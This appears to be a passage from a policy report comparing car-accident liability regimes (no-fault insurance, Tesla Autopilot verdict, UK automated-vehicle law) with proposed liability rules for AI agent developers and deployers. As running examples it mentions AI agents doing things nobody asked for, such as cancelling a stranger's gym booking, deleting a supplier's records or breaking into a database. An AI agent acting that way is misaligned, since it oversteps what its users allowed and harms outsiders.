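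Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied every state from 1968 to 1994. Because states choose their own laws, the researchers used each state's characteristics to predict how likely it was to adopt no-fault, and tried to correct for this when comparing death rates. Ghazal reports that deaths were 13–14% higher under no-fault when they recorded only whether a state had such a law, and about 7% higher when they measured the proportion of claims that the law kept out of court.

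In an earlier version of the study, described by Knowledge at Wharton, these adjustments reversed the result. Between 1982 and 1994, the death rate per mile was about 15% lower in no-fault states than in fault states. But drivers in fault states sped more, drank more and drove more miles on dangerous rural roads, and their emergency services were worse. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that no-fault raised death rates by 5.5–9.9%.

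*The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, a RAND study by Loughran (2001), found no such increase. It compared the change in accident rates in the 16 states that adopted no-fault between 1971 and 1976 with the change elsewhere, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between states, such as the number of rural roads. Neither accident rates nor signs of careless driving rose by more than chance could explain. Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later also found little or no effect.

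Cohen and Dehejia criticized earlier work because most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the two laws. Using data from 1970 to 1998, they compared no-fault with fault systems in which insurance was also compulsory. Deaths were about 6% higher under no-fault, which they convert to 2,400–3,200 lives a year across the United States. Deaths also rose more where limits on lawsuits were stricter, as one would expect if weaker liability was the cause.

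But when they used only the four-year window around each law, the estimated increase was less than a third as large and could have been due to chance. The margin of error ran from a small fall in deaths to a rise nearly as big as the main estimate. A short comparison like Loughran's might therefore miss a 6% increase. Some other gradual change in the same states might also explain the increase found in the longer studies.

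### Complete no-fault in Canada

Quebec should be a stronger test, because drivers there stopped being liable for injuries altogether. Ghazal summarises two 1992 studies of the change. Marc Gaudry used a statistical model of Quebec's accidents, and Rose Anne Devlin compared Quebec with Ontario between 1966 and 1984. Ghazal then examined seven provinces between 1975 and 2005. By 2005, Manitoba had adopted complete no-fault, Ontario had a partial version, and Saskatchewan let people sue only for lost income above a high threshold.

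| Study and province | Fatal accidents | Injury accidents | Damage-only accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudry, Quebec | +7% | +24% | +9% |
| Devlin, Quebec | +9.6% | +26.7% | +5.3% |
| Ghazal, Quebec and Manitoba | +6.3% | +4.9% | +9.3% |
| Ghazal, Saskatchewan | +4.1% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ghazal, Ontario | No clear effect | −6.7% | No clear effect |

The large increases in injuries in the two older studies are probably partly due to extra reporting, because a driver who hurt only himself through his own carelessness could claim under no-fault but had nobody to claim from under the fault system. The figures for deaths are more reliable, and all three studies of Quebec agree fairly closely on them.

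Ghazal's results also fit the American finding that stricter limits on lawsuits are associated with more deaths, but they aren't independent of the earlier work, since Devlin co-supervised the thesis. Ghazal had only three years of data from before Quebec's reform, too few to estimate its effect separately from Manitoba's. Ontario introduced restricted licences for new drivers at about the time it revised its no-fault rules, which might have hidden an increase in deaths there.

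The largest estimate comes from Ian McEwin, who used data from New Zealand and Australia for 1970 to 1981 and found that a switch to no-fault increased fatal accidents per head by 16%. New Zealand had gone as far as Quebec. The state paid accident victims at set rates and prohibited lawsuits for anything more.

### Why the estimates differ

States did not adopt no-fault at random, so a simple comparison of deaths in fault and no-fault states can mislead. American no-fault states had about 23% more injuries per mile than fault states, but fewer deaths, as we would expect in crowded places where people have many expensive but survivable collisions. If such states were the most likely to adopt no-fault, a simple comparison would hide an increase in deaths. It would exaggerate the number of deaths no-fault caused if the states with the most dangerous roads were the most likely to adopt it, but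 the American figures suggest they were not.

Ghazal's estimate for Canada rose from 4.2% to around 6% after a correction for which provinces chose no-fault. But the correction relied partly on whether a province had a public insurer, assuming that this affects deaths only through the choice of law. That seems doubtful, because a public insurer may also price risk differently or spend more on road safety. Cohen and Dehejia used a different check for the United States and found that recent changes in a state's death rate did not predict whether it would adopt no-fault.

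How insurers set premiums matters at least as much. Under a fault system, an insured driver who injures somebody rarely pays the damages personally, so the main financial penalty is a higher premium afterwards. Insurers in no-fault systems usually still work out who caused an accident and can charge that driver more. If they raise the premium by as much as they would under a fault system, switching to no-fault makes little difference to what carelessness costs the driver.

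In Quebec, premiums for injury cover did not depend on a driver's traffic violations until 1992. Devlin's data end in 1984, so her estimate may reflect this pricing as much as the loss of the right to sue. Cummins and his co-authors recommended keeping no-fault but charging bad drivers much more. This remedy makes sense in theory, but has less evidence behind it. When Ghazal allowed for lasting differences between provinces, changes in how insurers rated drivers had little visible effect on deaths.

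Fault and no-fault systems may also differ less in practice than in law. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, describes how insurers in fault states settle routine car claims by formula and often pay people who might lose in court. Because the two systems then treat many minor accidents in much the same way, a study comparing them could find no difference even if liability affects behaviour.

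Finally, drivers have reasons besides liability to be careful. Someone who runs a red light may be killed, and the police can still prosecute a reckless driver under no-fault. Cohen and Dehejia accept that drivers' fear for their own safety might make liability irrelevant, but they conclude from their results that it does not. No-fault can even give drivers a new reason to be careful, because they can no longer sue for pain and suffering if someone else hits them.

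Complete no-fault with premiums that ignored driving records probably increased road deaths. The evidence that partial no-fault did so is weaker, because the estimates depend heavily on the years studied and the method used. An increase of a few per cent and no effect both seem plausible.

### Making every driver insure

Compulsory insurance leaves the careless driver liable and is meant to ensure that there is money to pay the victim. Massachusetts required it from 1927, and 45 states did by 1997. The danger is that insured drivers may drive less carefully because they no longer risk losing their savings in a lawsuit, a problem known as moral hazard.

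Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of insurance on road deaths in states and years without no-fault. Compulsory insurance laws reduced the proportion of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. Comparing uninsured drivers with deaths directly could mislead, because people may buy insurance when they see that the roads are dangerous, so Cohen and Dehejia used only the changes in insurance that the laws caused. They estimated that each one-point fall in the proportion of uninsured drivers increased deaths by 2%.

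Together, these figures imply that a compulsory insurance law increases deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia directly compared deaths with and without such laws, they found no clear change. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once they were breaking the law, which offset the carelessness of the newly insured. This could explain a small total effect, but not the gap between the two results, since both measure the total. The results more likely differ because they cover different years, as the data on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. The 2% figure is therefore less reliable than the estimate for no-fault.

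Two other American studies reached different results. *On the Road Again* found that, between 1982 and 2006, death rates rose when states increased the minimum cover drivers had to buy. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) examined laws that let unauthorised immigrants obtain licences. Insurance coverage rose by 1% and claims increased, but deaths did not. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate implies that such a small rise in coverage would have increased deaths by only about 2%, which could easily have gone undetected in the study.

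If Cohen and Dehejia are right, compulsory insurance may not help the victims it is meant to protect. They are more likely to receive compensation, but there are more of them, and the policies often pay less than the full loss.

### When the owner pays for the driver

Some states also made a car's owner pay for harm that another driver caused, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. Auto Rental News counts 14 jurisdictions where this rule applied to rental companies. Most capped the amount owed, but New York did not. Congress abolished the rule for rental and leasing companies in 2005 through the Graves Amendment, which passed the House by 218 votes to 201.

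Both sides argued partly about prevention. Five years later, the rental industry complained to the Senate Commerce Committee that it could not control how its customers drove, and so faced liabilities "for which there was no best practice". An opposing witness told the committee that the states had kept the rule to give profitable companies a reason to promote safety.

The industry had the stronger argument. A rental company can maintain its cars and turn away obviously unfit customers, and the Graves Amendment left it liable for negligence in doing either. Auto Rental News later reported more lawsuits accusing companies of choosing their customers carelessly. Congress mainly removed liability for accidents that a company could have prevented only by renting out fewer cars.

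The stronger argument for the old rule was that it spread losses. Insurance Journal's *Federal Law Puts Brakes on Vicarious Liability for Auto Rental Firms* (2005) reports a warning from the New York congressman Jerrold Nadler that many New Yorkers own no car and so have no car insurance. If one of them rents a car and hits somebody, the victim may have nobody to collect from. Supporters of the federal law complained mainly about cost, and their leader, Sam Graves, said the old rule cost consumers $100 million a year. The trade magazine Auto Rental News reported that independent rental firms in New York had also been closing because they could not find affordable insurance.

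The dispute continued into 2026, when New York's highest court decided *Second Child v. Edge Auto*. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the court struck down a state requirement that the rental company's insurance pay first, because the requirement would have restored the owner's liability in another form. The dissenting judges thought Congress had deliberately left such insurance rules to the states, and warned that some victims could have no remedy.

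Evidence on whether the Graves Amendment changed the number of road deaths is hard to find. The amendment would make a good natural experiment, since only 14 jurisdictions had the rule it removed. It doesn't help us judge employers' liability, because it doesn't protect an owner who is also the driver's employer, as EL&F magazine points out. Employers also have far more control over drivers than rental companies do, because they can train them and set their schedules.

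The rental industry's argument would apply well to a company that rents out the computers on which somebody else's AI agent runs. It applies much less well to a developer, because a driver controls a rented car, whereas an agent chooses many of its own actions and the developer's training shapes those choices.

### What a driver risks and an AI company does not

A careless driver may die in the crash or go to prison, whatever the insurance rules. When an agent breaks into a stranger's database, nobody at the developer or deployer gets hurt, and the firm usually risks only money and reputation. Liability is therefore probably a larger part of an AI company's motive for being careful than of a driver's. Even if Loughran is right that no-fault did not make Americans drive worse, AI companies might still be less careful without liability. If Cohen and Dehejia are right, weakening liability led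 to more deaths even though drivers still had all their other reasons to be careful.

The comparison fits some deployers better than developers, because a careless deployer can lose its own files, much as a careless driver can be hurt in a crash. Firms also make decisions differently from drivers. A driver who glances at a phone is unlikely to be thinking about insurance premiums, but a developer can spend months deciding how much to invest in alignment and can ask its lawyers what an accident would cost.

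No-fault insurance would also work differently for AI agents because of who pays the premiums. Most people who claim on a no-fault car policy are motorists, so motorists as a group still pay for most driving injuries. Third parties harmed by AI agents may not use agents at all, so if their own insurers paid, the price of agents would not include the cost of that harm. A no-fault scheme for agents would therefore have to charge developers or deployers, as workers' compensation charges employers, with higher rates for those whose agents do more harm.

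## Automated vehicles and the shift of liability to manufacturers

When a car drives itself, the person inside can still decide whether to make the trip and how well to maintain the car, but the company that wrote the driving software controls how the car detects hazards and when it brakes. The company can change both in every car at once. A software update that recognises cyclists earlier makes the whole fleet safer, not just one car, as when a single driver learns to look out for them. A faulty update can make the fleet more dangerous just as quickly.

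Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, to describe how much of the driving a car does. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. At Level 3, the car also watches the road, but can ask the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. The higher the level, the more likely the manufacturer is to be the cheapest cost avoider. However, lawmakers have not simply made manufacturers liable, partly because they also want victims to get their money quickly.

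### The insurer pays first

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* applies to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, section 2 of the Act makes its insurer liable to anyone who suffers damage, including the person in the driving seat. The victim does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the vehicle was defective. Damages fall if the victim was partly to blame, and a person gets nothing if the only cause of the accident was their own carelessness in letting the vehicle drive itself in unsuitable conditions.

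The insurer can contract out of this duty only for an insured person's own losses, and only if that person altered the software in a way the policy prohibits or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. Once the insurer has paid, it can claim against anyone else who was liable for the accident, which according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) means anyone liable under the existing common law and product liability rules.

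The Act therefore changes who pays first without increasing what the manufacturer owes. If the insurer cannot prove a defect or negligence, it passes the loss on to car owners through premiums. The manufacturer may still have some incentive to make safer cars, because an insurer that handles thousands of claims can see which models crash most and charge their owners more. Buyers then have a reason to prefer a safer model even if they cannot judge the software. An insurer is also better placed than an injured pedestrian to sue the manufacturer.

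The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals mainly with criminal and regulatory responsibility. A "user-in-charge", a person who is in position to take control but is not driving, commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that the government can order this company to compensate road users if it breaks a regulatory requirement and they suffer loss or "annoyance". Ordinary injury claims still go to the insurer.

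Little of this has been tested in practice. The insurer's liability has been law since April 2021, but self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads in April 2025, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank. The 2024 Act is coming into force in stages. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for self-driving taxi and bus services became available in May 2026. From January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" unless the government has listed or authorised it. Much of the rest still needs detailed regulations. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of a ministerial letter (2026), the roads minister expects the full framework by late 2027.

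Germany had less to change because its Road Traffic Act already made a vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes, whoever was driving. In 2017 the legislature doubled the keeper's maximum liability for deaths and injuries in one accident, from €5 million to €10 million, if an automated system was driving. A 2021 law allowed driverless cars in approved operating areas, provided that a human "technical supervisor" can shut the car down remotely and the keeper's insurance also covers the supervisor's liability. As in Britain, an insurer usually pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

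An equivalent rule for AI agents would make the deployer's insurer pay the outsider and then try to recover the money from the developer. Under the British rule, the insurer can claim whatever another party owed the victim. A similar rule for agents should let the insurer avoid a contract term like OpenAI's cap on what it owes business customers, because the victim never signed the deployer's contract. But this would help only if the developer owed the outsider something.

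### The crash on Card Sound Road

The British rule does not cover cars that only assist a driver. An American case shows how a court may divide the loss when a human and a machine share control. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, overriding the 45-mph limit that Autopilot's cruise control applies on such roads. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

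According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the two sides agreed before the trial that McGee, the driver, knew it was his job to stop at stop signs. They also agreed that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up, and that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

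Other agreed facts counted against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither warned McGee of them nor braked. The owner's manual said drivers should use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla had the records but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

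In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Expert Institute, the victims' losses came to $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled. Insurance Journal describes the verdict as the first from a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

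Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in a brief supporting Tesla, lists three features that the victims' lawyers said the car should have had:

- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

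The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, and that the last would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there, risking rear-end collisions. It fears that companies will leave out helpful technology if adding some makes them liable for not adding more.

That is a reasonable objection to the braking feature but a weaker one to the block on unsuitable roads. The car already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it could apparently tell highways from other roads, and Tesla had already decided where drivers should not use automatic steering. Enforcing that decision in software looks cheap. It is less certain that the block would have saved Benavides Leon. The victims' own experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Drivers without Autopilot also run the same stop sign.

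Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. After the July briefs, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the case as pending.

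The jury's division makes sense given when each party could have acted. McGee was the cheapest cost avoider in the last five seconds before the crash, but Tesla may have been in the preceding three months, when it could have locked out a driver who kept ignoring warnings. Similarly, the deployer of an AI agent might be best placed to reject a single dangerous action, while the developer is best placed to notice that the deployer approves every action within a second.

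But dividing liability by percentages can leave victims without full compensation when one defendant cannot pay. McGee's 67% came to $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay or have insured. If Tesla owes only its own share, the victims bear whatever the driver cannot pay. Outsiders harmed by an AI agent would face the same shortfall if a small deployer shared liability with a large developer and could not pay its part.

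The division of losses also affects the incentive to invest. In the running example, a developer that bore 33% of losses would not fund even the first round of alignment research if it had 1,000 deployments, but would fund four rounds if it had 10,000. With punitive damages, Tesla's total bill is 1.9 times the victims' entire loss, and it would still be about 1.3 times if the appeals court made the reduction the states want. A company that expected to pay that much after every accident would have reason to spend more on prevention than the accidents cost. Juries rarely award punitive damages, though, so Tesla may expect to pay much less on average.

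### Claims against Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of this service with claims over more than 200 billion miles of human driving, adjusted to the areas where Waymo operates. The researchers worked for Waymo and for the reinsurer Swiss Re, which supplied the figures for human drivers.

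| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | −88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | −92% |

Waymo's advantage was almost as large over recent cars with driver-assistance features, with 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, published a comparison over 56.7 million miles that used crash reports instead of insurance claims. They found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers.

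Waymo has an interest in these results, and both injury claims in the 2024 study were still open. But the differences are much too large to be due to chance. Claims are also a better measure of harm here than they would be for AI agents, because people know when a car has hit them.

These studies measure how safe the cars are, and do not isolate the effect of liability. Waymo could be sued throughout the period, so there are no Waymo cars without liability to compare with. It could also lose its permits or passengers after a bad accident, which gave it another reason to make the cars safe. The studies also do not help much in deciding whether the developer or the deployer should pay, since Waymo both develops the driving software and runs the taxi service.

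### Making someone pay for every crash

Most cars may eventually drive themselves, and courts would then have few human mistakes to judge. For this situation, Steven Shavell proposed in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that the owners of self-driving cars be strictly liable for crashes, but pay the damages to the state.

Paying damages to the state solves a problem that Shavell had identified forty years earlier. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $50,000. To make the right decisions about how much to travel and how safe a car to buy, each owner should bear the full $100,000. Ordinary damages cannot achieve this, because one owner's payment goes to the other and their combined burden is always $100,000. If they pay the state instead, each can bear the full amount.

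As under the British rule, this liability would affect the manufacturer through its customers, once they or their insurers could tell from crash records which cars were safer. Victims would need compensation from another source, such as their own insurance. The proposal is therefore poorly suited to most harm by AI agents, because outsiders like the gym customer often have no insurance against it. It suits harm to online services better, since their operators can take precautions too.

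Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose a form of enterprise liability under which manufacturers would pay for bodily injuries arising from the operation of their highly automated vehicles, whether or not the vehicle had a defect. The scheme would replace lawsuits over those injuries and would begin once about a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated. Until then, ordinary liability law would continue to cover the mix of human and automated driving.

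Gifford expects the law to move in a similar direction. He argues that a new technology changes accident law through the number and severity of the injuries it causes, the difficulty of proving who was responsible, and the technology's usefulness to society. For automated vehicles, he predicts something like workers' compensation.

Abraham and Rabin's scheme is clearly better than the British one at making manufacturers invest in safety, because the manufacturer bears the whole cost of injuries from its vehicles without anybody having to prove a defect in millions of lines of code. But the scheme relies on features of cars that agents lack. A crash is easy to recognise, and a vehicle has one identifiable manufacturer. When an agent deletes a supplier's records, it may be unclear whether the deletion was an accident or what the user wanted, and several companies may have built parts of the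 agent. The scheme would also start only once a quarter of vehicles are automated, and there is no obvious equivalent threshold for agents, since nobody registers them.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

Interface proposes borrowing the idea of autonomy levels from vehicle law. Its scale for AI agents runs from Level 1, a simple agent with a narrow task, to Level 5, where the agent decides what to do and how, with little human intervention. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels. As the agent's autonomy increased, liability would shift towards a group that includes the model's developer and the makers of the software around it. Courts could hold the members of this group jointly responsible, so that victims would not have to work out which member made the mistake.

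Liability should follow control, which is consistent with De Chiara and colleagues' finding that developers should bear more as human checking becomes less useful. But a car's automation level describes what it can do on certain roads, where the manufacturer can test it. Agents have no fixed operating area. The same agent might book a gym class one day and edit a payroll the next, and its developer may never have tested it on that payroll system. Interface acknowledges that cars have a more limited domain and that no authority certifies agents as safe before people use them. It concludes that users need to take more care in choosing an agent than in choosing an authorised self-driving car.

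A more serious difficulty is that the deployer often chooses the agent's level of autonomy, by granting it access and deciding whether it must ask for approval before each action. Suppose, as in one version of the running example, that the developer has invested in alignment and that supervision costs $2,000 per deployment. A supervised agent causes $2,500 of expected harm a year, and an unsupervised one causes $5,000. If the deployer is liable for supervised agents and the developer for autonomous ones, a deployer that switches off approvals saves $4,500 in supervision and liability costs, although the total cost rises by $500. The developer could correct this through its prices only if it knew which setting the deployer had chosen.

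Interface warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they thought they would be "off the hook", and says that neither users nor developers should escape liability entirely. But its scale gives little guidance on how to divide the loss. It also treats Level 3 inconsistently, saying in one passage that responsibility starts to move to developers at that level and in another that it stays with users.

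Developers could exploit the levels as well. Interface hopes that higher liability for autonomous agents will encourage developers to build in approval steps. Some would be useful, but a developer could also keep its agent at a level where the user pays by adding approval requests that nobody reads. Tesla's Level 2 classification made McGee responsible for watching the road, but the jury still held Tesla partly liable for letting him ignore it. Courts should be equally willing to look beyond an agent's official level.

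A better test would be which decision led to the harm. A deployer should be responsible for giving an agent access it did not need, or for switching off a check that would have caught the mistake. The developer should be responsible when an agent with reasonable access does something nobody asked for. Under this test, most of the responsibility for the gym cancellation would fall on Anthropic and perhaps the makers of OpenClaw, with a smaller share for Andrew if he could have required the agent to ask first.

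The British rule could spare the outsider this argument, because the deployer's insurer would pay at once and then argue with the developer over how to split the cost. But if a single cancelled booking costs $50 to put right, the insurer would not pursue the developer, because doing so would cost far more than it could recover, and the developer would pay nothing. An insurer with 10,000 similar claims against agents built on the same model would have $500,000 at stake and a reason to sue, provided it had recorded which model each claim involved.

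## How current law and proposed bills choose between developer and deployer

In the United States, state law that courts developed for people and physical goods usually determines whether a developer or deployer is liable to a third party. Congress and campaign groups have begun to propose replacements, which differ mostly in how they treat the deployer.

### American law in 2026

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes the obstacles to suing for negligence after an AI agent does harm. The victim has to show that a particular firm caused the harm, and often that the firm could have foreseen it, even though several firms may have shaped what the agent did. Negligence follows the cheapest-cost-avoider test only loosely, because it makes careless firms pay whether or not they could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

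The victim's own carelessness can reduce or defeat the claim. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of damage to an online service, and a jury finds the service's operator 20% at fault for weak security. By Haykel's count, the operator would recover nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia or Washington, D.C., and $800,000 in nearly every other state. If the operator were 55% at fault, it would recover nothing in another 33 states.

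Someone waiting for a gym class is unlikely to be at fault but may still struggle to recover damages. American courts are reluctant to award them for negligence that causes only financial or emotional loss, and a cancelled booking involves no injury or damaged property. Hacking law may not help either. The main American statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the same article, Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a human did it, without anyone having to pay for it under current law.

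Product liability would make the developer pay for harm caused by a defect, if courts accept that an AI system is a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, but this may be changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot.

A court could also treat the agent like an employee of the deployer, making the deployer vicariously liable for its wrongs. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that the employer takes on all of the employee's fault. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. Under the same rule, a company that replaced a clerk with an agent would pay for the agent's mistakes as it did for the clerk's.

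Treating the deployer like an employer fits the best-risk-spreader test quite well, since a business can insure against its staff's mistakes and include the cost in its prices. But an employer is liable only for an employee's wrongful acts, so a court would have to decide what counts as a wrongful act by software. In theory an employer can also recover the money from the employee, but an AI agent has no money, so the deployer would have to pursue the developer.

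A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 without calling the software an employee. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Haykel reports that the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including what came from the chatbot.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, so a developer and a deployer can still blame each other. Nguyen and colleagues note that, under a 2026 Colorado law, courts will divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only when certain automated decisions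 break the state's anti-discrimination laws.

### Strict liability in Europe

The European Union's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect in its product even if it took reasonable care. A developer that sells an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that substantially modifies one. A deployer that only uses an AI agent is not liable under the directive, although it may be liable under national negligence law.

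If several firms are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. A firm that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. The directive therefore serves both tests by placing the loss on the firms that design the product and protecting the victim if one of them cannot pay.

However, the directive leaves out many of the losses that AI agents are likely to cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the destruction of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, and businesses cannot claim. The developer might have to pay if an agent deleted a family's photographs, but the directive would not cover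 the loss if the agent deleted a supplier's records, paid the wrong account or cancelled a gym booking.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded this defence. The defence weakens the incentive that strict liability gives developers to research unknown flaws.

### The administration and the AI LEAD Act

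The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build", as Stanciuc reports. According to Eastland, Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to do so.

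Bessent's principle would place the loss on developers, but existing law may not. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in the law, especially for model developers. To make developers pay reliably, the administration probably needs Congress to change the law.

The most detailed bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. Like the other federal proposals described here, it would have to be reintroduced in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Developers would be strictly liable for such a defect, even to people with whom they had no contract. The bill includes financial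 and reputational injury, so it would cover many losses that the European directive leaves out.

A deployer would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request if the developer was a party, subject to the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the victim could not get compensation from the developer, the deployer could be liable in its place. The deployer could then try to recover the damages and its legal costs from the developer.

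This arrangement treats the developer as the cheapest cost avoider and the deployer as a backup source of compensation. It gives deployers a reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before choosing its model, which is easier than checking the model's alignment. But the backup may be inadequate in a correlated loss. If a developer with $200 million caused $1 billion of harm, the deployers might have to pay in its place, and their right to recover the money from the bankrupt developer would be worth little.

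The bill also does little to make deployers careful. A deployer that gives an agent an unnecessary password to the payroll system has neither modified the agent nor intentionally misused it. The victim might still have a negligence claim under state law, since the AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it. If the developer and deployer are both liable under the bill, each would be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm that its own conduct caused. That wording is confusing, because joint and several liability normally lets the victim collect more from a firm than that firm's own portion.

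National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports complaints that the bill's standards are vague and could stifle innovation. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Liability for past harm compensates victims but cannot make past conduct safer.

### Other proposals in Congress

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In the running example, a developer that had already invested in alignment would still pay for the remaining $5 million of harm a year.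 This rule resembles enterprise liability, and it satisfies both tests as long as the developer can pay.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have a narrower bill on hacking by agents. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This negligence standard follows the cheapest-cost-avoider test. The bill also covers deployers, since operators as well as developers would face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

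Two other discussion drafts differ on the deployer. The SAFE AI Act, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

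Some proposals would protect developers or users from liability. Haykel describes the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would shield developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals use their systems, if the developers published detailed documentation. Having to pay for errors instead would encourage the professionals to check an AI system's advice, but De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that developers would then underinvest in reliability that users cannot observe. Pearson (2026) proposes shielding end users from negligence claims, which would leave them with little legal reason to supervise their agents.

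### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, one of two bills the Future of Life Institute has written for legislatures to adopt, would designate the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model caused harm, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a legally sufficient cause of that harm would be jointly and severally liable. A firm that paid could recover from the others according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

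Courts deciding whether the model was defective would have to consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the agent in time. An approval button that nobody could use properly would not be enough to protect the developer. The developer would also have to keep test results and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against the developer. This could help outsiders considerably, because they rarely have evidence of their own.

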